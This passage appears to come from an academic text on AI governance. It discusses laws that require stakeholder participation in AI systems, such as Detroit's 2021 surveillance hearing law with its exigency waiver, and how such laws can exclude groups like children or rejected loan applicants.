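Jauhar and colleagues propose a law defining the legitimate stakeholders, which would leave the rater less choice. The survey of AI practitioners gives some reason to expect companies to take such a law seriously. Although only 28% cited legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, those who did ranked them second in importance among their reasons. Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, in which a company would report how it had agreed the system's purpose with affected communities.

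Exceptions can undo much of the effect of rules that require public input. After the campaign against facial recognition, Detroit passed a law in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. The law waives these requirements in "exigent circumstances" and lets the police decide what those are.

Laws can also exclude people. One researcher on social welfare systems told Delgado and colleagues that children had no say in the systems that affected them because the law did not treat them as capable of making decisions. A law that lists whom to consult can leave people out too. If it required lenders to consult their customers, a lender could comply without hearing from anyone it had refused. To reach people with thin credit files, the law would have to cover everyone a lender scores, including those who never applied.
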